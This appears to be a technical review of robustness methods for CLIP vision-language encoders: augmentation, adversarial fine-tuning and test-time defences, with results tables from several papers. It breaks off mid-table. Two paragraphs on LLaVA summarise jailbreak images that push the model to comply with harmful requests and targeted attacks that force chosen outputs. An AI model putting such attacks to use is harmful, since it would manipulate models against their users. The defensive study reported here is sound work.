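The stronger augmentation improved accuracy on new photographs about as much as the gain in ImageNet accuracy would suggest. It didn't improve accuracy on drawings and other renditions, so effective robustness on those sets fell. The line extends almost 6 points beyond the classifiers used to fit it, so the exact effective robustness values are uncertain, but the lack of gain on the two sets doesn't depend on the line. A small CLIP model trained on captions of the form "a photo of a {label}" showed a similar pattern. The same change in augmentation raised its ImageNet accuracy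 from 50.5% to 59.0%, but its ImageNet-R accuracy only from 17.4% to 18.3%.

Li and colleagues got a more favourable result with stronger alterations and web images. They trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder on parts of WebLI, a Google collection with about 3.4 billion English image-text pairs. The basic version used no augmentation, only resizing. The others used crops and flips, RandAugment (a few operations picked at random from a list, such as rotations and colour changes), or a stacked version of RandAugment.

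All three kinds of augmentation improved accuracy when training made 30 passes through the data. Training on 25 million pairs with stacked RandAugment gave results comparable to training on 50 million without augmentation. The augmented models also did better on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than unaugmented models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so their effective robustness improved.

Two differences could explain why augmentation helped with drawings here and not in the earlier experiment. RandAugment changes colours and tones much more than cropping does, so it may make a model rely less on the colours and textures of photographs. The datasets also differ: WebLI comes from the public web and probably contains many drawings, whereas ImageNet-Captions consists of Flickr images from ImageNet. If so, augmentation would be helping the model learn more from drawings already in its training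 data. Training on both datasets with both kinds of augmentation would separate these explanations.

The benefit depended on showing the model each image more than once. When Li and colleagues trained for a single pass, augmentation lowered zero-shot accuracy. A likely reason is that a model can't memorise an image it sees only once, so altering the image adds no variety and may make its caption less accurate. This fits OpenAI's reasoning that a training set of 400 million pairs left little need for augmentation. Developers with smaller datasets have more to gain from it.

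### Adding noise to embeddings

Developers often fine-tune a CLIP model on labelled images, and augmentation can help at this stage too. Choi and colleagues argue that the usual alterations have reached their limits. Their standard recipe combines CutMix, Mixup, RandAugment and DropPath, which randomly switches off parts of the network. For an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B, this recipe raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.02% to 81.17%. Adding AugMix did not raise accuracy further (81.16%), and neither did adding random erasing, which blanks out part of the image (81.14%).

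Their alternative, Aether, adds noise to an image's patch vectors. If $Z$ holds these vectors and $\eta$ is random noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, the network receives

$$\tilde{Z} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\eta$$

With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the software multiplies the vectors by 0.949 and the noise by 0.316. The squares of these factors add up to 1, so if the values in $Z$ have a variance of 1, like the noise, their variance stays at 1. Combined with the standard recipe, Aether raised ViT-B's accuracy to 82.25%.

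The noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Noise added to pixels loses this property in the network's first layer. If that layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix $P$, pixel noise with variance $\sigma^2$ has covariance $\sigma^2PP^\top$ in the patch vectors, so it is stronger in some directions than in others. Choi and colleagues measured a ratio of 8.4 between the strongest and weakest directions for pixel noise, and about 1.15 for noise added to the vectors. They argue that isotropic noise is better for training. However, real differences between images also pass through the first layer, so uneven noise may be closer to the variation the network processes in use.

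Pixel augmentation helped CLIP itself more than the paper's argument implies. Fine-tuned on ImageNet, CLIP scored 83.05% without the standard recipe, 84.10% with it, and 84.37% with both the recipe and Aether. The standard recipe therefore provided about 80% of the total gain. Aether also improved CLIP's retrieval of captions for COCO photographs, from 52.1% to 53.4%, and of photographs for captions, from 32.9% to 33.6%.

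None of these tests measures natural distribution shift, and gains on ImageNet are poor evidence of robustness to it. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that even training a linear classifier on a frozen CLIP encoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but raised it on ImageNetV2. A fine-tuning method can therefore improve a model's score on ImageNet while making it worse at recognising drawings.

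### Changing the words instead of the pixels

Changing "a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog" means replacing one word, but making the same change to an image is difficult. *CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to make CLIP less sensitive to style. It divides the information behind an image or caption into content, which determines the class, and style, which covers everything else. An alteration that changes only the style satisfies premise 1. The theory it builds on also requires every aspect of style to change, which crops and colour changes cannot achieve.

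Cai and colleagues keep both CLIP encoders frozen and train a small network on top of the text encoder. The training texts follow a template, such as "a realistic painting of a large red car". Ten colours, three sizes, eight image types and two art styles give 480 prompts per class. They make a second version of each prompt by deleting one or more of these details or changing their order. A contrastive loss then trains the network to give both versions similar embeddings and to separate them from other prompts. Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, they can apply the network to image embeddings, although it was never trained on images.

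For comparison, they also trained the network on images. They generated one picture from each prompt with the image generator Stable Diffusion, then altered them with random crops and colour changes. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in per cent with the prompt "a photo of a {label}". Each dataset shows the same classes in several kinds of image, such as the paintings and sketches in PACS.

| Method | PACS (7 classes) | VLCS (5) | OfficeHome (65) | DomainNet (345) |
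|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Altered generated images | 96.5 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 51.6 |
| Altered prompts | 97.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 59.0 |

Altering the prompts improved results on all four datasets by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Training on the generated images helped slightly on the two datasets with few classes but made results considerably worse on the other two. Crops and colour changes may have removed details needed to tell similar classes apart. The generated images may also have been poor examples of some classes, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

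Part of the benefit of altered prompts comes from their wording rather than from images. The average gain over CLIP was 2.5 points when the prompt was the class name alone and 5.7 when random noise was added to it. The method trains a separate network for each dataset, using that dataset's class names. Training needs no labelled photographs, but a user who changes the list of classes may have to retrain the network.

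Cai and colleagues also report a small amount of protection against attack. Zero-shot accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 point under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255. The attack may have been weak, because undefended CLIP still scored 29.1% on PACS under it. In Su and Balogh's tests on other datasets, CLIP's accuracy fell almost to zero at half that budget.

### Retrieved and generated images

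Cropping a photograph of a retriever produces another view of the same dog, while collecting new data can add different dogs, drawings and backgrounds. Two methods lie between these. Retrieval takes existing images from a large collection, usually by searching for captions that mention the class, and is useful in few-shot adaptation, where a developer has only a few labelled images per class. Generation makes new images with a model trained on a large collection.

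In the YFCC experiment, choosing and balancing the training images improved accuracy much more than changing how the software altered them. Fang and colleagues found their labelled images by searching for class names. The search found 280,351 images for the most common class, one for the rarest, and none for 47 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A model trained on images drawn at random from this set scored 15.0% on ImageNet. Drawing equally from every class raised this to 32.1%, and searching for synonyms as well raised it to 34.5%. Replacing crops, flips and colour changes with RandAugment then added 1.2 points.

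Retrieved labels are also unreliable, because a caption can mention a church without the photograph showing one. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 32.1% after one pass through the data to 27.1% after five, probably because the model began to learn the wrong labels. A retrieved image can therefore violate premise 1 even when it satisfies premise 2 better than an altered image does.

Retrieval can only find images that are already in the collection. Judging by Nguyen and colleagues' results, a developer preparing a model for sketches would do better to search Shutterstock than YFCC, and one preparing for unusual viewpoints might start with RedCaps. A generator can produce sketches even for a class that has none in the collection, as long as the images match the prompt.

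## Adversarial training as worst-case augmentation

Training on retrieved and generated images can prepare a model for drawings or unusual viewpoints, but not for an attacker who computes the most harmful change to a particular photograph. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on such changes, so it does not depend on premise 3, that training on sampled alterations protects against those an attacker chooses. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on the training objective and the training images.

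### One training step

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) give a typical recipe. They start from OpenAI's CLIP, leave the text encoder unchanged and train the image encoder on batches of 128 ImageNet photographs. For each batch, they run ten steps of PGD against the current encoder, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255. They then adjust the encoder's weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.

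Suppose the batch includes the golden retriever photograph whose similarities with "golden retriever", "Labrador" and "tennis ball" were 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22. If the attack swaps the first two values, the probability of the right class falls from 87.6% to about 12%. The loss, here the negative log of that probability, rises from 0.13 to 2.13. The weight update then makes the encoder a little less sensitive to the pattern that caused the error, and the software computes a new perturbation the next time the photograph appears in a batch.

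Each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so a training step takes roughly 11 times the usual amount. Schlarmann and colleagues limit the total by training for only two passes over ImageNet. They estimate that this takes 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP, which made 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs.

### What the loss protects

Most of the methods follow these steps and differ in the loss that the attack raises and the training lowers. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses class labels:

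$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability the current model assigns to the correct class. The attack moves the image's embedding away from the text embedding of "a photo of a golden retriever", and training moves it back.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It uses only the prompts for the training classes, so training can freely change an image's similarity to any other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length too. Changes in length don't affect zero-shot classification, but they can affect LLaVA, because its language model receives the encoder's output with its length intact.

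PMG-AFT, the method of *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), keeps TeCoA's loss and adds guidance from a frozen copy of the original CLIP. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, reuse this guidance in a method of their own. In the notation used here, and leaving out any weights on the terms, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta)\right) + \text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right)$$

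where $p_0$ stands for the original model's predictions. The middle term keeps the new model close to the old one. The last is a consistency penalty like AugMix's, with an attacked copy instead of random ones.

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels or text at all:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

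The attack moves the embedding as far as it can from $f_0(x)$, the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training updates the encoder to reduce that distance. Since $\delta = 0$ is within the budget, a small loss also means that clean images keep almost the same embeddings as before.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves similarities with every possible text. If an embedding moves by a distance $D$, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most $2D$ divided by its length before or after the move, whichever is longer. If the longer length is 10 and the distance is 0.1, the limit is 0.02. Even a change that small could be enough to switch the label from golden retriever to Labrador, so the guarantee is useful only if the distance is very small.

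In practice the distances are not that small, but FARE greatly reduces them. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by an average squared distance of 903.8. Under attack, the average squared distance from the original clean embeddings was 81.9 for FARE and 335.0 for TeCoA. Without an attack, it was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, so most of TeCoA's distortion comes from fine-tuning.

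### FARE and TeCoA as classifiers

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder than ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with both methods, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They tested the encoders on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack, using 1,000 images from each. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other sets, clean | Other sets, 2/255 | Other sets, 4/255 |
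|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either perturbation budget used in training. Doubling that budget helps against the stronger attack but lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points.

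The drop in accuracy varies widely between datasets. Training at 4/255 reduced accuracy at classifying car models from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and to 22.5% with TeCoA. ImageNet contains plenty of cars but hardly any satellite images, which may be why FARE could not preserve the embeddings of satellite images.

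FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 is an artefact of one medical dataset, PCAM, which has only two classes. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, as a model would if it always gave the same answer. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, which leaves clean accuracy as FARE's advantage in this experiment.

### A robust encoder inside LLaVA

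The large vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use the original ViT-L/14 encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced it with the fine-tuned encoders and left the rest of each model unchanged. The table shows LLaVA's CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) for captions of COCO photographs and its percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The scores under attack come from 500 images per task.

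| LLaVA's encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

The language model had not been trained with these encoders, yet its caption score fell by only 11% with FARE trained at 4/255. It fell by 24% with TeCoA, as expected, since TeCoA distorts clean embeddings more. OpenFlamingo's average score over four tasks also fell less with FARE (from 53.0 to 47.5) than with TeCoA (to 41.9). Its score under attack rose from 0.4 to 14.3 with FARE and 13.7 with TeCoA.

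These figures depend heavily on the attack. With the FARE encoder, OpenFlamingo had a caption score of 55.6 under an older attack. The attack that Schlarmann and colleagues designed reduced the score to 21.7 on the same images and took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

The protection was much stronger against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six sentences, such as a warning to sell stocks, using 25 images per sentence and 10,000 steps per image. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 images with the original encoder and on none with either encoder trained at that budget. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it succeeded on five images for TeCoA and three for FARE. However, a model that avoids the attacker's sentence can still produce a wrong caption, and untargeted attacks still cut the caption score by more than half.

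Attackers without access to a model can compute a perturbation on a different one. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to fool OpenFlamingo, then tested them on LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5 with the original encoder but was 108.8 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreak images, which are designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With ordinary images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. With a jailbreak image perturbed by up to 16/255, it complied with 24 using the original encoder but only 15 using FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23, respectively. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

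On clean images, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 made LLaVA somewhat more likely to misjudge whether an object was present. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and to 59.9% with TeCoA.

### Captions in place of labels

Class labels describe little of what an image shows, and FARE uses no text at all. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, use detailed captions instead. Before the training, a vision-language model describes each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. The loss adds a contrastive term to FARE's:

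$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - f_0(x_i)\right\|_2^2 - \lambda \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\lambda$ is 10. The attack moves the image away from everything its caption mentions, including the dog's breed, its colour and the lawn.

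Measurements on 10,000 images support this reasoning. Attacks with TeCoA's loss lowered the average similarity between an image and its class label from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered its similarity to the caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Attacks with the new loss lowered similarity to the caption to 0.091, compared with 0.157 for FARE's loss.

Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a CLIP encoder with smaller patches than ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They tested it on 16 other datasets using AutoAttack with the same budget. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The fourth row shows results for the new loss with class labels instead of captions.

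| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other sets, clean | Other sets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.6 | 30.1 | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| FARE | 50.6 | 20.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE with labels | 58.0 | 26.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| FARE with captions | 51.9 | 19.6 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Adding labels to FARE mostly helped on ImageNet, while adding captions helped on the other datasets. PMG-AFT may be at a disadvantage here. According to *AGFT* (2026), another paper on adversarial fine-tuning, PMG-AFT was developed on a smaller dataset than ImageNet, so its default settings may not suit ImageNet.

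The reason captions help is less clear. Waseda and colleagues emphasise descriptive words, because removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, scored 25.6%. The benefit may come mainly from naming more of the objects in the picture.

With the larger ViT-L/14, the caption method had the highest clean accuracy over 12 datasets, at 57.2% compared with 54.5% for FARE. Its robust accuracy was slightly lower than FARE's, at 24.7% compared with 25.5%. PCAM distorts this comparison too, since FARE scored the same 48.0% on it with and without an attack. Over the other 11 datasets, robust accuracy was 24.3% with captions and 23.5% with FARE.

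### How much the training images matter

Su and Balogh report far worse results for the same methods. They took their fine-tuned encoders from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025). The encoders were all ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned at 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Over 13 other datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 62.57% to 35.63% with TeCoA, 37.93% with PMG-AFT and 46.50% with FARE. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.11% to 8.54%, 9.87% and 4.14% respectively.

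Waseda and colleagues also tested on 12 of the 13 datasets, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the average accuracies over these 12, in per cent, calculated from the two papers' results for each dataset.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.3 | 9.2 | 43.1 | 23.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.8 | 10.7 | 43.7 | 23.3 |
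| FARE | 49.8 | 4.5 | 51.7 | 22.1 |

Encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet were two to five times as robust and had higher clean accuracy. The attacks can't explain the gap, because Waseda and colleagues used AutoAttack, while Su and Balogh used a weaker attack, ten-step PGD. The choice of encoder explains little of it, because a ViT-B/32 that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with FARE at 4/255 averaged 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy on their 13 datasets.

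The training recipes also differ. Xing and colleagues describe an attack of two steps of 1/255 for their models trained at 1/255, but don't say whether they kept it for the 4/255 models. If they did, the training attacks could have used at most half the budget unless they started from a random perturbation. Their learning rate was also five times as high as in the ImageNet experiments, but this probably doesn't explain the low robustness. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, robust accuracy rose slightly, to 23.8%, and clean accuracy fell to 44.4%.

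Models trained at 1/255 better show the effect of the training images. Mao and colleagues' original TeCoA encoder was also a ViT-B/32 trained with two attack steps, but on ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues found that it had 50.3% clean accuracy and 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255. The Tiny ImageNet version scored 40.3% and 26.5% on a partly different collection of datasets. The gap is therefore still about 10 points with the same budget, encoder and number of attack steps, though the number of training passes may differ.

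The small dataset apparently leads to overfitting. On Tiny ImageNet itself, TeCoA trained at 1/255 raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 70.9% and reached a robust accuracy of 48.6%, almost twice its average elsewhere. Fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet without attacks lowered clean accuracy on Su and Balogh's 13 datasets by 6 points, so adversarial training doesn't cause all of the loss. Su and Balogh consider the low robustness a significant limitation of adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet. The results on ImageNet confirm that this limitation doesn't apply to adversarial fine-tuning in general.

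Even ImageNet is narrow compared with CLIP's training data, so *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trains on a million image-text pairs from the web with CLIP's contrastive loss. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together so that they match the wrong captions. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, and steady improvement as the number of pairs grows. The method also penalises changes in the embeddings, which helps clean accuracy, while PMG-AFT's penalties on the predictions help robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the most recent variant, uses the original text encoder to limit how far each image's embedding drifts.

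### Adding ordinary augmentation

A developer can combine random and worst-case alterations by first altering the image at random and then attacking the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, t(x)+\delta, y)\right]$$

For ordinary classifiers, adding data augmentation to adversarial training did not help at first. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes earlier experiments with mixup and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. Both slowed the decline, but neither beat stopping training at the peak.

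The paper found that augmentation did help when combined with weight averaging, where the final network uses the average of the weights from many points in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mixup gave lower peak robust accuracy than ordinary cropping without averaging, but higher robust accuracy with it. CutMix worked best, and the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising throughout training. A later version, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), explains that networks from different points in one run have about the same robust accuracy but make different mistakes. Averaging their weights works somewhat like combining their predictions in a vote, and augmentation keeps the later networks good enough to be worth including.

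This finding may not carry over to CLIP. Robust overfitting develops over many passes through a small dataset, whereas the ImageNet recipe for FARE makes only two passes. Augmentation might help more on Tiny ImageNet, where overfitting is severe. CutMix is awkward to combine with captions, but FARE could use it because FARE's loss needs no text. *AGFT* mentions one related method for CLIP, GLADIATOR, which modulates noise in the encoder's features during adversarial fine-tuning. GLADIATOR also encourages the features to use more dimensions, so its results alone would not isolate the effect of noise.

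A fair test would fine-tune CLIP with FARE on ImageNet four times, with and without CutMix and with and without weight averaging. It should measure clean and robust accuracy on other datasets.

### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning is meant to repair an encoder that already relies on fragile patterns. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead use attacks while the image encoder is learning to match images with captions. Their model, ΔCLIP, is trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs, with equal shares of original and machine-written captions. The attacks are designed to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, which training then lowers. The text encoder is trained on clean data beforehand and then frozen.

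Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation to CLIP training, which is already expensive. To save some of it, they start with two attack steps on images of 112 by 112 pixels. They then use three steps at 224 by 224, which is four times as many pixels, and finish with four steps at 336 by 336.

The table compares ΔCLIP with FARE, trained at 4/255, and with the original ViT-L/14 that FARE started from. All figures are percentage accuracies, and the attacks have a budget of 4/255.

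| Test set | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 80.2 | 40.7 | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 56.7 | 30.9 | 68.3 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 46.1 | 21.6 |

FARE loses only 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 25 on ObjectNet and 47 on ImageNet-A. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore protect a model against tiny perturbations while making it much worse at handling natural distribution shift. ΔCLIP avoids much of this loss and is far more robust under attack.

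The comparison overstates what adversarial pretraining alone achieves, because ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder (ViT-H/14), larger images, more training data and an extra captioning loss. Training a model with the same design and data but without attacks would show how much the attacks reduce clean accuracy. Fine-tuning that model with FARE would then show whether attacks during pretraining are worth the extra computation.

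One experiment does suggest that the early training matters. Wang and colleagues also attacked LLaVA during instruction tuning, using perturbations that made it predict the wrong next word. This made LLaVA more robust when its encoder was ΔCLIP, but with ordinary CLIP the model failed completely.

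## Averaging predictions over altered copies

A test-time defence works on each image as it arrives, without changing the model's weights. The most common kind makes several altered copies of the image and combines the model's predictions on them. Adversarial fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, which requires training images and usually lowers clean accuracy.

The alterations are mostly the familiar random crops, flips and colour changes, but they now come after the attack. In training, the developer draws the alterations first, so the attacker can later choose a perturbation that they don't cover. At test time, the attacker computes the perturbation first, and a random crop then shifts it out of line with the image patches it was computed for, while the dog usually stays recognisable. Random alterations can therefore protect against an attacker's chosen perturbation at test time,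 even though premise 3 holds only weakly in training, provided that the attacker has not planned for them.

### From many views to one answer

The software first makes the views, often 63 altered copies plus the original, and CLIP computes class probabilities for each. Some views are useless because a crop may show only the lawn. Many methods therefore discard views on which the model is uncertain, which they measure by the entropy of the probabilities:

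$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The last step is to combine the remaining predictions, for example by averaging them. The simplest version, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), averages the predictions on all views. TTE remains a standard baseline, and *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence with TTE.

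A made-up example with four views of the golden retriever shows how averaging can work or fail. The table gives the probabilities, in per cent, of golden retriever, Labrador and tennis ball before and after an attack on the original image.

| View | Unattacked | Entropy | Attacked | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88 / 11 / 1 | 0.40 | 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.11 |
| Close crop | 80 / 18 / 2 | 0.57 | 60 / 38 / 2 | 0.75 |
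| Mirrored crop | 70 / 28 / 2 | 0.68 | 55 / 43 / 2 | 0.77 |
| Mostly lawn | 40 / 25 / 35 | 1.08 | 38 / 30 / 32 | 1.09 |

Without an attack, the software discards the view of the lawn, and the other three give the retriever an average probability of 79.3%. With the attack, it discards the same view but keeps the original image, which now has the lowest entropy. The averages become 38.7% for the retriever and 59.7% for the Labrador, so the final prediction is wrong even though the model classified both crops correctly. Low entropy shows only that the model is confident, and a successful attack often makes it very confident in a wrong answer.

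Averaging over more views would help. In the attacked original, the Labrador scores 97 points higher than the retriever. In each view like the mirrored crop, the retriever scores 12 points higher, so adding nine such views would put the retriever ahead in the average.

### Tuning the prompt for each image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu, Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses the views to adjust the text instead of counting them as votes. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with four adjustable vectors that start out as the embeddings of those words. Both encoders stay frozen. For each image, TPT selects a set $B$ of low-entropy views, averages their predictions to get $\bar p$, and changes the vectors to lower the entropy of that average:

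$$L_{\text{TPT}} = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} p_b$$

One step of this tuning is usually enough. CLIP then classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, and the software resets the prompt for the next image.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, split this objective into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\left[H(p_b) + \text{KL}(p_b \,\|\, \bar p)\right]$$

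Lowering the first part makes the prediction on each view more confident, while lowering the second, which has the same form as the consistency penalty in AugMix, brings the predictions closer together. In the example, the second part is 0.02 without the attack, because the predictions on the three selected views nearly agree. With the attack it rises to 0.20, and lowering it moves the correct predictions on two of the crops towards an average that favours the Labrador.

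R-TPT therefore keeps only the first part. It also answers with a weighted vote over all the views, including those left out of the tuning. The weights depend on each view's reliability, which is its average cosine similarity to its $K$ nearest neighbours among the other views:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}$$

Here $f_i$ is the embedding of view $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its nearest neighbours. A softmax turns the reliabilities into weights. The attack has moved the original's embedding away from the crops' embeddings, so the original gets a low weight. If the four weights in the example were 4%, 36%, 36% and 24%, the vote before any tuning would be 50.6% for the retriever and 40.3% for the Labrador.

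MTA, by Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), achieves a similar result without tuning anything. It combines the views' embeddings with the mean-shift algorithm, which starts at one point, moves to a weighted average of nearby points, and repeats this until it settles where the points are densest. In the example, it would probably settle near the two crops, and outliers such as the attacked original would have little influence.

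### Gains on natural distribution shift

TPT was meant to help with unfamiliar images, not attacks. Sheng and colleagues tested it and several alternatives on ImageNet and the four shifted sets, using CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and 64 views made with AugMix. The table gives percentage accuracies on unattacked images.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
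| CLIP | 58.2 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 21.8 |
| Plain average | 58.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| TPT | 60.7 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| MTA | 60.4 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 27.5 |
| R-TPT | 60.9 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 34.0 | 28.4 |

TPT, MTA and R-TPT each raise average accuracy on the four shifted test sets by about 3 points. Most of this looks like a general improvement, since accuracy on ImageNet also rises by 2.2 to 2.7 points. The gains on sketches are smaller than those on ImageNet. ImageNet-A is the exception, with gains of 4.7 to 6.6 points. Plain averaging lowers accuracy on renditions and sketches, perhaps because it gives equal weight to every view, even those that preserve little of the picture.

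The gains also depend on having many views. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) repeated the comparison with 15 altered views per image. R-TPT's average over the shifted sets was only 0.8 points above CLIP's, although TPT still gained 2.6 points.

### Gains under attack

For the robust accuracy figures below, the researchers attacked the model alone, without averaging, tuning or any other test-time defence, so the figures don't show how the defences would fare against an adaptive attack. Sheng and colleagues justify attacking the model alone by arguing that attackers can download CLIP but don't know what its user has added.

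Sheng and colleagues also tested the methods with the ViT-B/16 encoder on eight smaller datasets, against 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The averages below leave out the aircraft dataset because its robust accuracies equal its clean accuracies for every method, even undefended CLIP, which is almost certainly an error. Kim and Um measured 0.0% robust accuracy for undefended CLIP on the same dataset, with a different encoder and a smaller attack budget.

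| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| TPT | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain average | 63.4 | 35.2 |
| MTA | 67.7 | 30.7 |
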